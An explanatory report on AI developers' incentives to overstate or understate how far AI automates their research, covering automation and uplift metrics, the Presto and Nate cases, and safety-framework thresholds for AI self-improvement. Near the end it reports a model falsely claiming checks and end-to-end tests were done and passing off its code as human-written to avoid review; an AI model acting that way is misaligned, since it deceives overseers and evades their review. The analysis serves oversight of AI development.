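# AI developers' incentives to overstate or understate how much they still need human researchers

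## What does it mean for human researchers to be indispensable, and who measures it?

AI research automation is the use of AI systems to develop AI, from writing code to choosing experiments. The leading developers all practise it, and in 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic published detailed figures on how far it has gone. Those figures bear on how much the companies still need human researchers, but nearly all the evidence on that question comes from the companies themselves. They have an incentive to tell investors, customers and recruits that AI does most of the work, and to tell regulators and a worried public that people remain necessary and in charge.

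Much of the evidence concerns Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, because it has published the most detail. Publishing more gives critics more to criticize, so the number of criticisms against a company is a poor guide to its honesty.

### What agents do and what people decide

In *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), the research group Epoch AI tries to list the tasks in the AI research cycle. It identifies more than sixty, in six groups: deciding what to work on, designing experiments and systems, building code and datasets, running the training and the tests, analysing the results, and communicating them. At some point, somebody must also decide whether a promising method deserves a far larger and more expensive training run. Epoch AI rates each task from 0 (AI adds nothing) to 5 (AI does the whole task with little or no human involvement), and calls these ratings quite subjective.

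AI agents, models that work through a task in many steps and run programs as they go, have advanced furthest in the middle of the research cycle. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that by May 2026 Claude was writing more than 80% of the code merged into the company's codebase. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that in mid-August the company's research organisation ran agents for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour.

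Even in the middle of the cycle, agents' success varies by task. OpenAI followed up in November with estimates of how often agents finish research tasks without human help. The rate was 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing the code that serves a finished model to its users, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). On tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October, and on tasks of four to eight hours it rose from 13% to 35%.

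People still make most of the high-level decisions in AI research. When OpenAI sorted its agents' output into Epoch AI's six groups, high-level planning made up a minimal fraction of it. The company's staff still choose what to research and which findings to follow up, and they decide whether to scale up, halt or release a system. Anthropic similarly writes that Claude can match or beat skilled people at executing a well-specified experiment, but that large gaps remain in its judgement about which goals to choose.

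The line between research that needs humans and research that doesn't is moving. In an experiment that Anthropic published in April 2026, Claude agents worked on the open AI safety problem of whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The score was the share they closed of the performance gap between the weak supervisor alone and the strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in roughly a week. The agents closed 97% over 800 cumulative hours and designed every experiment themselves. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rubric, and the result did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models.

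Human work can also change without disappearing. In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) expect that as AI takes on more of the research pipeline, people may shift towards checking that experiments were designed and run correctly.

### Indispensability as a counterfactual

Human researchers are indispensable to the extent that a developer would make less progress with fewer of them, or with none. Measuring this directly would mean removing researchers and observing the effect, which no developer is likely to do. People therefore rely on proxies, and a common one is the share of the work that AI performs.

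The share of steps that AI performs can be a very poor measure of how much a project still needs human researchers. Suppose a project has nine steps that each take a researcher one day, such as writing the code and launching the runs, and a tenth that takes nine days, which is working out whether the result is real and worth scaling up. If AI does the nine short steps in a few minutes, it performs 90% of the steps but only cuts the project from eighteen days to about nine. Better AI at those steps could save only minutes more. If the researcher leaves, the project can't finish unless the AI makes the final judgement itself. In that case, the company's loss depends on how much better the researcher's judgement was than the AI's, which might be a great deal or hardly at all.

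The example illustrates what computer scientists call Amdahl's law, the principle that the parts of a process that have not sped up limit the pace of the whole. This has already happened at Anthropic, where human code review became the new bottleneck as Claude produced more code. The book chapter *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* presents a fuller economic model, in which AI's effect on a field depends on the share of research tasks that AI performs, its productivity at those tasks and the strength of the bottlenecks. A developer that publishes only the share therefore leaves out two of the factors needed to estimate AI's effect.

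The example assumes that the tenth step stays fixed, which is disputed. Anthropic argues that most progress in AI is incremental (scale something up, see what breaks, fix it, try again) and that Claude now excels at this kind of work. Its less conservative reading is that research taste may be one more ability that AI systems lack for a time and then acquire. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) describes an opposite possibility, an "expanding pie", in which progress keeps requiring new kinds of human contribution as AI takes over the old ones. If that happens, AI's share of today's tasks could approach 100% while people remained central.

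The definition also doesn't specify how many researchers to imagine removing. A company might be unable to do without human researchers entirely, yet lose little if a third of them left. An executive there could truthfully tell a reporter that people remain essential, and a manager could also be right that the last hundred hires had added very little.

### Uplift and its variants

Uplift is how much more a person or company achieves with AI than without it, given as a multiple. Because this comparison removes the AI rather than the researchers, high uplift does not imply that people are dispensable. In the ten-step project, AI doubles the speed, but the researcher is as necessary as before.

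"Indispensable" is also a loose term, and a productivity multiple such as "4x" means little until its author specifies what it compares. *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, a post from the AI safety research organisation Redwood Research, offers a useful set of definitions. It responds to the system card (the document a developer publishes with a model to report its capabilities and safety tests) for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview.

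The central definition there is serial labour acceleration, which is how much faster all employees would have to become, working without AI, to benefit the company as much as its AI tools do. The speed-up applies to everything employees do, including meetings and thinking. Parallel labour acceleration instead uses the number of staff the company would need for the same benefit, assuming the extra staff had the same mix of skills and knowledge. Redwood Research considers multiplying the number of staff much less useful than multiplying their speed by the same factor.

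Current-work acceleration is how much slower last week's work would have gone without AI. It can be very high without much research progress, because people who have AI take on jobs they would otherwise have skipped. In April 2026 Claude shipped more than 800 fixes for a class of software errors at Anthropic, and the engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to do the same. Anthropic offers this as an example of work that would not have happened otherwise. The estimate is a fair measure of the labour in those fixes but a poor guide to their value, since the company had been content to put them off.

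The fraction of work done by AI, such as its share of lines of code, is a separate quantity, and Redwood Research finds it hard to convert into any of the others. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, also finds code output hard to relate to research productivity.

The progress multiplier is how many times faster AI capabilities improve because of AI assistance. It is usually much smaller than the uplift on single tasks, because progress also depends on computing power for experiments and training runs, and speeding up researchers doesn't by itself give a company more computing power.

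### Why outsiders depend on the companies

To estimate any of these quantities, an outsider would need access to the models, the logs of what agents did, and the staff who can say what they would have done without the agents, all of which the companies control. The newest models are especially hard to assess because developers use them internally before release and sometimes never release them widely. When Anthropic reported a fourfold productivity gain from Mythos Preview, the model was not publicly available. Redwood Research described the figure as roughly the only direct public evidence of how much the model was speeding up work.

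Developers sometimes choose to give outsiders access, as when Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR evaluate their most capable internal models for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). Otherwise the public relies on what Toner and colleagues call "patchy, voluntary releases of information". OpenAI argues that governments should require developers to publicly track their progress towards self-improving AI, and it promises to keep publishing in the meantime.

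A company that publishes voluntarily also chooses its definitions and measurement methods. OpenAI counts every member of its research organisation as a "researcher", including people who build infrastructure or manage projects. Its data on agent use cover most of that use, but not all. OpenAI uses an AI classifier to judge whether an agent succeeded at a task, and Anthropic uses a Claude model. None of this is improper, and both companies disclose it, but readers cannot check the resulting percentages by recounting the underlying sessions.

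### Lying, selection and misjudgement

A developer overstates automation, and so understates how indispensable human researchers are, when it reports that AI does more of the research than it really does. It understates automation when it reports that people are more necessary, or more in control, than they really are.

A developer that overstates or understates its need for human researchers may be lying, selecting true numbers that mislead, or sincerely believing a wrong estimate. These causes need different remedies. Penalties and inspections can deter lies, but they are less effective against selective reporting, which may contain no false statement to punish. A developer can guard against selective reporting by committing, before the data come in, to the measures it will publish. Neither remedy corrects an honest mistake, which requires a better way of measuring.

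One of Anthropic's tests shows how much the choice of cases can affect a comparison between models and human researchers. The company took 129 moments from real research sessions in which a researcher had taken an unproductive detour, and asked Claude models what they would have done next. A separate Claude, which could see how each session had turned out, preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion to the human's choice 64% of the time. Anthropic then ran the test on 127 moments where the human's next move had been strong, and the models' suggestions won only about 20% of the time. Anthropic disclosed that it had picked the first set for its human errors, and it reported the second result in a footnote, which it could have omitted without making any of the other numbers incorrect.

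Selective reporting works just as well in the other direction. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) cites two points from OpenAI's November report, the finding that agents finish nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks alone and the company's statement that "humans are still central to AI development". A spokesperson could make human researchers seem more necessary just by omitting the finding, or less necessary by omitting the statement.

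The best example of sincere misjudgement is a March 2026 poll of 130 Anthropic research staff, in which the median respondent estimated that Mythos Preview had increased their output fourfold. Anthropic expects that the true gain was somewhat lower, partly because many respondents may not have thought through the subtleties of the question, and partly because METR has found that developers can overestimate how much AI helps them.

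Outsiders often cannot tell whether an error in an AI developer's report came from carelessness or from wanting a particular result. METR (2026) reviewed the research section of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report and found that the company had counted one missing survey response as a negative one, an error that either cause could produce.

### What depends on the answer

The leading developers have safety frameworks, which are published policies that tie precautions to particular capabilities. A capability threshold is the level of ability at which stricter precautions become due, and some thresholds concern AI research itself. According to Redwood Research, Anthropic counts a doubling of the pace of AI progress as dramatic acceleration when it considers the risks of automated research. An estimate of how much human staff still contribute therefore affects decisions about safeguards, which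 may come late if the estimate understates automation. Chan and colleagues add that companies need such data to judge whether human review is keeping up with AI output, and that policymakers need it to decide whether to require a minimum of human involvement.

Developers also have a financial stake in the answer. Nolan (2026) reported in *Fortune* that Anthropic, valued at almost $1 trillion, was preparing to go public when it published its essay on AI building itself. OpenAI repeated its figure of 3.1 agent-workdays in a post about what customers gain by spending more on its models.

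Finally, forecasters use the companies' figures to estimate when AI might take over AI research altogether. Epoch AI observes that they mostly extrapolate what is easy to measure, such as computing power or the length of tasks that AI can complete, because they lack direct evidence about the research itself. A credible figure for uplift would change these forecasts considerably. The Redwood Research post put serial labour acceleration at Anthropic at about 1.55. If the true figure were four, the post's median forecast for the automation of coding would shorten from four years to about 1.3, and its forecast for AI that matches people at AI research from five years to two and a half. At the time, the public knew almost nothing about how Anthropic had conducted the survey behind the fourfold figure.

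## What does a developer gain by reporting that AI does most of the work?

An executive who announces that AI writes most of a company's code is addressing investors, customers, job applicants, rivals and politicians, and nearly all of them have some reason to reward a high number.

### Investors and customers

In March 2025, at an event held by the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank, the moderator asked Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, what could halt AI's progress. One of his three answers was a stock market disruption large enough to deprive AI companies of capital. If people came to believe that the technology would stall, he said, the companies would not get enough money and the belief would come true. By the same reasoning, a developer that convinces investors that progress is fast makes fast progress more likely.

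In spring 2026, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told investors at AI Ascent, a conference run by the venture capital firm Sequoia Capital, that AI was writing about 80% of the company's code. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI president says AI is now writing 80% of the company’s code* (2026), OpenAI had raised $122 billion that year and hoped to go public at a value of up to $1 trillion. The article argues that claims like Brockman's are a significant part of the case for spending that money on computing power.

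Listed companies also have to satisfy shareholders. In October 2024 Google reported that AI generated more than a quarter of its new code. *Over 25% of Google's code is now written by AI* (McKenna, 2024) noted that critics were then accusing the big technology companies of praising their AI spending on earnings calls without showing any effect on productivity or savings. The code figure gave Google a partial answer to that complaint.

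The developers also sell the coding agents whose success they report. Boris Cherny heads Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. In January 2026 he wrote on X that AI had written 100% of his code for more than two months (Nolan, 2026, *Top engineers at Anthropic, OpenAI say AI now writes 100% of their code*). He repeated the point in a talk to start-ups in March (Station F, 2026, *Boris Cherny, Anthropic*). In June he told a Fortune conference that he had not written a line of code by hand for about eight months, and that Anthropic's biggest business customers were heading the same way (Fortune, 2026).

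Amodei told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in February 2026 that executives at a large company first have to decide that, say, $50 million for Claude Code is worth it, and then explain to the people below them why it makes the company more productive. Both steps are presumably easier if the seller's own engineers have stopped writing code by hand.

Google also presented its most recent figure to customers first. In April 2026 its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, wrote that AI generates 75% of the company's new code, up from 50% the previous autumn. His blog post appeared during Cloud Next, Google's conference for cloud customers. MediaPost's *EU Watchdog Eyes Google Agentic* (2026) reports that he also boasted in the post about how heavily customers were using Google's models.

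404 Media's *Google Employees Internally Share Memes About How Its AI Sucks* describes employees joking that the company's AI was bad at coding and made their jobs harder. The jokes don't contradict Google's 75% figure, which counts code that AI generates and developers then review, according to The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written by AI*. AI could generate three quarters of the code and still leave reviewers with a lot of extra work.

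### Recruits, rivals and governments

There is less evidence of a recruitment motive. Cherny told Fortune in January that he had never had so much joy in his daily work, because Claude did the tedious parts. An OpenAI researcher who posts under the name Roon wrote that programming had "always sucked" and that it was good to be rid of it. Such remarks might well attract engineers choosing between employers, but they may simply be what the speakers think. Cherny has also predicted that the job title of software engineer could disappear during 2026, as Munis (2026) reported in *‘It’s going to be painful for a lot of people’*. That prediction seems unlikely to help recruit software engineers.

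A developer that reports AI does most of the work suggests that it has a growing lead over rivals, since models that speed up its research should help it build better models sooner. Amodei told Patel that Anthropic believed it was ahead of its competitors. Patel objected that the leading developers swap places every few months, which is hard to reconcile with enormous gains from the last coding model. Amodei replied that coding models gave a total speed-up of perhaps 15–20%, up from about 5% six months earlier, so the effect had only just begun to matter. He was willing to give a modest number when the question was about overall speed rather than lines of code.

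Once several companies publish high figures, a low one starts to look like failure. Meta was aiming for a level similar to Google's by mid-2026, according to Semafor's *Google CEO says 75% of company's new code is AI-generated* (2026). Such targets also put pressure on staff. In Michigan Public's *Tech CEOs say the era of 'code by AI' is here* (2025), an NPR report, some software engineers described pressure to please their superiors by making up work that appeared to use AI. Han-Chung Lee, a machine learning engineer cited by The Next Web, argues that companies typically produce their internal productivity figures to hit adoption targets that nobody can audit. An executive could therefore overstate automation in good faith by repeating a number that employees had reason to inflate.

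Politicians matter most to a company that argues for caution, because they are unlikely to act on a danger they consider remote. At the Council on Foreign Relations, Amodei said the public's lack of awareness kept him up at night and that he was trying to spread the message. He also conceded that he might be wrong and "high on my own supply". Someone who sincerely believes the public underestimates AI may find it easy to excuse a little exaggeration.

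### Did AI write 90% of Anthropic's code?

At the same event in March 2025, Amodei forecast that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. He said it might be writing essentially all code within twelve months, although programmers would still have to specify what they wanted and make the main design decisions. He did not make clear whether he meant code at Anthropic or code everywhere.

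The six months ran out in September, when Amodei said that Claude was writing "70, 80, 90%" of the code at Anthropic. He went further with Marc Benioff, the chief executive of Salesforce, telling him that the forecast was "absolutely true" within Anthropic and at several companies it worked with. When Benioff asked whether he meant all the code at Anthropic, Amodei said it was true on many teams but not uniformly. Journalists mostly left out this qualification. Cherny was more careful in an NPR interview that autumn. He said that Claude wrote most of the code but declined to give a percentage, because Anthropic was still working out how to measure it precisely.

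Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*, written about seven months after Amodei's forecast, concludes that the forecast had probably failed even if it applied only to Anthropic. From public statements and private conversations with employees, the post estimates that AI was writing around 50% of the lines that Anthropic merged into its codebase, and about 90% on a minority of teams. The company-wide share might be closer to 90% if one also counted short scripts that people run once and discard, but few listeners would have understood Amodei to be including those.

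The post criticises Amodei mainly for not admitting that his forecast had failed, and less for making an aggressive one. It points out that he has incentives to seem right and to make AI progress look fast. It also praises him for making forecasts at all, and warns that criticism may teach executives to avoid specific ones. That concern seems justified, since nobody could have proved Amodei wrong if he had only said that AI would soon write a great deal of code.

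The claims still varied by speaker. In January 2026 Cherny wrote that AI generated "pretty much 100%" of the code across Anthropic, while a company spokesperson told Fortune that the figure was between 70% and 90%. In February Amodei told Patel that the 90% forecast had come true at Anthropic, but called it "a very weak criterion". He explained that AI could write 90% of the lines without doing 90% of an engineer's tasks, and could do 90% of the tasks without reducing the demand for engineers by 90%. By May, fourteen months after the forecast, Anthropic's published figure was only "more than 80%" of merged code.

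Amodei's prediction seems to have been too early rather than wildly wrong. It is more troubling that the figures given on social media and on stage were higher than those from Anthropic's spokesperson or publications. The incentive to impress could explain this, but so could the speakers' surroundings. Claude writes about 90% of the code for Claude Code, so Cherny may have assumed that the rest of the company resembled his own team. In either case, Redwood Research sensibly advises giving little weight to Amodei's offhand statements and more to precise claims in documents such as system cards, where Anthropic has more checks against error.

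Brockman's 80% is harder to assess because its meaning is unclear. The Next Web points out that it could mean AI wrote 80% of the lines in OpenAI's codebase, or only that AI helped in some way with 80% of the coding. Brockman added that "it's hard to know what percent is not" written by AI, which is closer to the second meaning, according to the article. An investor in the audience could easily have assumed that AI wrote 80% of the code.

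### OpenAI's automated research intern

OpenAI has also set itself a public deadline. In an October 2025 livestream, chief executive Sam Altman called it "plausible" that the company would have an intern-level AI research assistant by September 2026 and a "legitimate AI researcher" by March 2028. OpenAI announced on 6 September 2026 that it had reached the first goal. Engadget's *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern* (2026) quotes both statements.

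OpenAI defines a research intern as a system that can complete clearly specified research tasks under a person's direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher several days. It says it met its goal of building one, "according to our measurements". Gear Live's *OpenAI Says It Built an ‘Automated Research Intern’* (2026) objects that OpenAI itself chose the target, decided what would count as reaching it and did the measuring.

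The objection is fair, but OpenAI did not invent the definition at the last minute. In March 2026, *OpenAI is throwing everything into building a fully automated researcher* (Heaven, 2026) had already described the planned intern as handling tasks that would take a person a few days. The description did change, from "autonomous" in March to "under human direction" by September. That sounds like a retreat, although human interns also work under direction.

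A more serious problem is that the definition does not specify how often the system must succeed or how much help it may receive. OpenAI reports that over the previous six months, more than half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range involved at least one human intervention. Those are the longest tasks its announcement discusses, and they are much shorter than a few days. The company also says agents still need a lot of human steering, especially as tasks become more complex.

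These results suggest that OpenAI had not reached its goal if an intern has to finish multi-day tasks reliably and alone, but it may have reached it months earlier if an intern only has to finish some of them with a researcher's help. The company could therefore have announced success at almost any point in 2026, and it did so in the month Altman had named.

Meeting one deadline makes the next one more believable, which helps a company raising money for a 2028 goal. But OpenAI also admitted in its announcement that it did not yet know how to reach fully self-improving AI safely, and warned that overall progress would probably not keep pace with its measurements. Kahn (2026) reported in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published an essay the same day hoping for voluntary slowdowns and supporting mandatory safety rules.

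### Are warnings about self-improving AI a form of marketing?

On 4 June 2026 Anthropic published *When AI builds itself*, warning that AI might soon be able to develop its own successors. A week earlier the company had confidentially filed for a public share sale, and in the previous month it had overtaken OpenAI as the most valuable AI developer, at $965 billion. *Anthropic warns AI could soon build itself without human involvement* (Nolan, 2026) reports that some observers suspected the company of trying to stir up excitement before the sale. The suspicion is natural because investors would highly value a company that was close to automating its own research, however dangerous its product.

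The timing is weak evidence, however, because Anthropic was raising money for so much of the year that almost any publication date would have fallen close to a fundraising effort. It was reportedly planning a $10 billion round in January (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's head of Claude Code on how the tool won over non-coders*) and was in talks to raise at least $30 billion more in May (Entrepreneur, 2026, *The Man Behind Anthropic's Claude Code Hasn't Written a Line of Code*). The share sale might explain when Anthropic published or how dramatically it wrote, but it does not explain where the view came from, because Amodei had been giving similar warnings since at least March 2025.

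Another reply is that such a warning invites regulation, which a company that cared only about its share price would have little reason to encourage. The essay asked for people outside AI companies to take part in the decision, and Anthropic said it would bring together policymakers, researchers and civil society to discuss it.

This answers the charge of hype but not an earlier charge by David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump. Sacks accused Anthropic of a "regulatory capture agenda", meaning that it wanted rules that would slow its rivals. Anthropic rejects the accusation. If Sacks were right, though, regulation prompted by the warning would benefit Anthropic rather than hurt it.

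Anthropic's defenders can also point to the essay's statement that AI could not yet improve itself without people, which a marketer could have left vague. The company's call for a pause is weaker evidence in its favor. Anthropic supported one only if several well-funded developers in several countries stopped under the same conditions, and Nolan considers such an agreement unlikely. A company risks little by supporting a pause that will probably never happen. In February Anthropic had dropped its own pledge not to train a model unless it could guarantee in advance that its safety measures were adequate. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, said that stopping alone "wouldn't actually help anyone".

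In a thread that Willison (2026) quotes, the AI researcher Jeremy Howard argued that if the leading developer wants to slow self-improvement, it should stop using its best model for frontier research and let everyone else use it. Anthropic instead used its best model in its own research, and it had just announced hidden safeguards that would make the public version less helpful to anyone building competing models. Howard does not want a slowdown himself, so his complaint is about consistency.

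Anthropic withdrew the hidden safeguards after researchers protested. It had justified them by pointing to recent models' ability to speed up their own development. Its concern about this ability may have been sincere, but the safeguards would also have held back its competitors.

### Hidden workers at Presto and Nate

Some companies outside frontier AI have hidden human labour behind claims of automation. Presto Automation sold a voice system for taking orders at drive-through restaurants. It told investors that the system eliminated human order taking and that more than 95% of orders needed no intervention. But according to the US Securities and Exchange Commission's *In the Matter of Presto Automation Inc* (2025), people had to enter every order in the original version of Presto's own technology, and about 70% of orders in a later pilot version. Many of these workers were in the Philippines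 and India.

Presto calculated its 95% rate by counting only interventions by restaurant staff, not those by the workers abroad. Its executives knew this was misleading. In January 2023 one of them objected that investors were hearing about high accuracy when "AI is doing NONE of the work". Presto raised roughly $59 million in two offerings while it was making the misleading statements, and corrected them only after it learned of the SEC's investigation. The average rate for its technology then turned out to be 85%, even by Presto's own narrow measure. The company settled without admitting or denying the findings.

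The fraud case against Albert Saniger, founder of Nate, a shopping app that supposedly used AI to complete purchases, is still unproven. US authorities charged him in April 2025, and he pleaded not guilty that December, according to MLex's *Former Nate CEO pleads not guilty to US fraud charges* (2025). *The First Real Test* (2026), by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, calls it the first case about AI disclosures to head towards trial rather than a settlement.

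The SEC's complaint (2025) alleges that an investor asked Saniger in February 2020 how often a person had to step in. He replied that the automation succeeded 93% to 97% of the time, although contract workers were completing virtually every order by hand at the time. In June 2021, the month Nate closed a $34 million funding round, an employee told him that the automation rate was "essentially zero". Saniger allegedly kept engineers on standby during demonstrations and gave them a list of potential investors whose orders they should complete quickly. He also sold $3 million of his own shares. *Tech CEO Charged In Artificial Intelligence Investment Fraud Scheme* (U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York) adds that he restricted access to the dashboard that displayed the automation rate and sometimes called the data a trade secret.

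Investors in both companies cared about the automation rate. One analyst told the SEC's investigators, in effect, that knowing how many orders people handled would have affected the analyst's rating of Presto's stock. But the cases cannot show how common such deception is, because regulators only bring cases against companies they catch. They are also weak evidence about whether frontier developers lie, since customers use those developers' coding agents every day and can see that the agents write code. Redwood Research accused Amodei of endorsing a figure of 90% when the truth was perhaps 50%. That alleged overstatement is much smaller than claiming 93% when the true rate was zero.

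Presto is the closer parallel because its rate left out the people who entered the orders, just as the share of code written by AI leaves out the people who specify and review that code. The AI developers have been much more open about those people. Google described its 75% as code that engineers review, Cherny told NPR that an engineer should review every line, and OpenAI published how often its researchers had to intervene. Still, outsiders can't test how much of OpenAI's research AI is doing, even in the way that one of Nate's investors tested its app before investing. According to the SEC, that investor came away believing that the app worked as Saniger had described.

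## What does a developer gain by reporting that people are still needed?

An investor may pay more for a company whose AI does most of the research, but the same achievement can oblige that company to tighten its security, delay a release or stop developing a model. Most of these obligations come from safety frameworks that the developers wrote themselves.

### How thresholds reward a "no"

Once a developer has set a threshold for AI research automation, its staff test each new model and judge whether it has reached the threshold. If they decide it has, the company must take the precautions it committed to, which may cost money and take time. Otherwise, work continues as before.

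Company insiders make this judgement. At OpenAI, a group of leaders called the Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, senior management accepts or rejects the advice, and a board committee oversees the decision. At Anthropic, specialists write up their findings, colleagues comment, and the company's Responsible Scaling Officer makes the final decision. The incentive can affect either process without anyone lying, because the evidence is usually mixed and it is tempting to ask for one more test when a "yes" would delay a launch.

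The table summarises the thresholds for AI research in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025), and Anthropic's policy as the company describes it in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of one model.

| Developer and threshold | What the AI must do | What a "yes" brings |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | Have the same impact as giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024 | Security controls that meet the company's High standard |
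| OpenAI, Critical | Work as a superhuman research scientist, or deliver a new generation of model in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and keep that up for several months | A halt to development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards |
| Google DeepMind, acceleration | Make AI progress substantially faster than in the past | Stronger protection against theft of the model, and a safety review before release or large-scale internal use |
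| Google DeepMind, automation | Do all the work of any Google team that improves AI, at a similar cost | The same review, with stricter security |
| Anthropic, automated research | Fully automate, or dramatically accelerate, the work of large, top-tier research teams | A published account of the risk and of the safeguards against it |

OpenAI's Critical level carries the heaviest penalty and is very hard to apply. *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* objects that the framework has no working definition of a "generational improvement", no way to compare successive releases, and no number for "several months". The post adds that OpenAI's threshold is a fivefold speed-up, while Anthropic's is twofold. If "several" means three, OpenAI could make fifteen months of progress at the 2024 pace before the speed-up indicator confirmed a problem. The other indicator, a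 superhuman research scientist, might give an earlier warning, but OpenAI would have to recognise that it had one. The post proposes the simpler rule of halting when an independent body finds that a model succeeds half the time at tasks that take a person two months.

### Anthropic's new thresholds

Until February 2026, Anthropic's policy included a threshold called AI R&D-4, which a model would reach if it could do all the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at the company. Reaching the threshold would have required Anthropic to adopt stricter security and explain in writing how it had dealt with the risk of a model pursuing its own goals.

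Version 3 of the policy dropped AI R&D-4. It has one threshold for automated research, shown in the table, and another for AI systems that people rely on heavily and that have enough access and independence to do lasting damage. Anthropic calls the second threshold "similar in spirit" to AI R&D-4. It believes that several of its past models would meet this second threshold and accepts without argument that Mythos 5 does.

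Anthropic therefore no longer had to say whether a model could replace a junior researcher, which was convenient at a time when it was already relying partly on staff surveys for the answer. But it now concedes more than it did under the old wording, probably in part because conceding has milder consequences. Under version 3, it must publish an analysis whenever a model is significantly more capable than those whose risks it has already discussed. It may also conclude that a model has passed a threshold and that existing safeguards are good enough. This weakens both the incentive to answer "no" and the original promise.

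Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, published in April, reported that the model's capabilities had risen faster than the earlier trend. Anthropic attributed the extra gains to causes other than AI-accelerated research. It concluded that the model had not sped up research enough to compress two years of progress into one, but held this conclusion "with less confidence than for any prior model".

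The June card for Mythos 5 gives two reasons for the same answer. The model did not seem close to replacing Anthropic's research staff, especially senior staff, and Anthropic saw no sustained doubling in the pace of progress that it could attribute to AI. Mythos 5 was above the historical trend by about as much as Mythos Preview had been. Anthropic argues that this gap should have grown if AI were speeding up its own development and each gain were leading to further gains.

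That is a reasonable argument, although it rests on only two models. The summary at the front of the card is more reassuring than the detail, since it describes the model's capabilities as "on the expected trendline of improvement". The word "attribute" is also open to interpretation. A developer whose progress doubled could attribute the gain to larger computers or a new hire's idea, and it might be right, but an outsider would need its internal records to check.

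Anthropic supports its claim about research staff with examples of Mythos 5's mistakes. The model reported that a software release was healthy without checking properly, said it had tested work from end to end when it had not, and tried to pass off its code as a person's to avoid a second review. These examples are good reasons to keep people checking the model's work, but weaker evidence about its research ability, because a brilliant researcher could also be careless and dishonest.

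Anthropic judged the model's research ability too modest to cross its own threshold but serious enough to withhold from competitors. After it withdrew the hidden safeguards in Fable 5, the public version, it replaced them with visible ones that still restrict help with building large models. The two judgments are compatible, since a model can help rivals considerably without doubling anyone's pace, but the company took the ability more seriously when it considered who else might use it.

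### OpenAI's finding on GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. At the launch briefing, Greg Brockman told reporters that he personally believed OpenAI had reached artificial general intelligence, and ended with "Welcome to the AGI era", according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). The company also said that other models had played a significant part in supervising Astra's training, a first for OpenAI.

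The same day, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) concluded that Astra did not reach even the High threshold for AI self-improvement. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) begins with the model's Critical rating for cybersecurity and leaves the self-improvement finding out of its seven most important points. Three days later, OpenAI announced that it had built a research intern and said its data fitted a widespread impression among staff that agents were "meaningfully accelerating research progress". Yet the framework describes the High threshold, which Astra had supposedly not reached, as a sign that AI self-improvement "may be beginning to accelerate".

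These statements can all be true, because an intern is junior to a mid-career engineer and research can speed up noticeably without reaching the High threshold. The figure of 3.1 agent-workdays per human workday doesn't settle the matter, because it measures only how long agents ran. Kahn described it as more than three days of "research output", which is a much stronger claim than OpenAI made.

OpenAI defines its High threshold by a model's impact on the company's researchers, but the tests in its card measure how well Astra performs set tasks. The most realistic test used 41 bugs from OpenAI's own experiments, each of which had taken experienced researchers hours or days to fix. Astra scored 78.05%, equivalent to 32 of the 41. OpenAI writes that this was below its "indicative threshold" but doesn't give the number in the discussion. For biology, by contrast, it states a threshold for each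 test and explains how it arrived at each one.

The other tests have similar limits. In one, Astra had to speed up the training of a small language model on a single chip, and in another it had five hours to improve an existing model. OpenAI acknowledges that the first test does not show Astra can run training at the largest scale. The company introduced these tests with its previous model, after one older test became too easy and another turned out to contain unsolvable problems. Those are sound reasons for a change, but changing the tests makes it harder to follow progress over the years.

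OpenAI published evidence about impact in its post of 6 September rather than in the system card. By mid-August the median researcher was using more than $600 of AI a day at customer prices, and researchers were each running more experiments than at any time since tracking began in January 2025. One team had stopped holding help sessions because so few people came. OpenAI did not compare any of this with the High threshold in that post. Most of the data predate wide use of Astra, so they describe what weaker models were already contributing.

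The High threshold does not require a model to work alone, since a mid-career engineer working as an assistant would also take instructions and corrections. The agents' frequent need for human help on longer tasks is therefore not enough to justify a "no".

OpenAI's finding is defensible, but the company has not shown enough of its reasoning for a reader to rely on it. OpenAI also had less to gain from a "no" than the general mechanism suggests. For self-improvement, the only precaution a High rating requires is a set of security controls, and Astra already needed those because of its High rating in biology. A "yes" would therefore have added almost no requirements under OpenAI's own rules. But it would have signaled to governments and the public that self-improvement might be starting, and it would have left Critical, which requires a halt, as the only remaining level.

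### What did a "yes" cost?

The cybersecurity rating shows what happens when OpenAI does declare its highest threshold. On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out Critical capabilities in Astra and was pausing any internal work on the model that did not yet meet stricter security requirements.

The following week, OpenAI's computing power for reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on Astra-class models fell by a further 59.2%. The amount for other models rose by 17.2%, offsetting about 85% of the fall. OpenAI says researchers seem to have found other uses for the chips. The company also delayed Astra's release for more safety tests, but launched it less than four weeks after the announcement.

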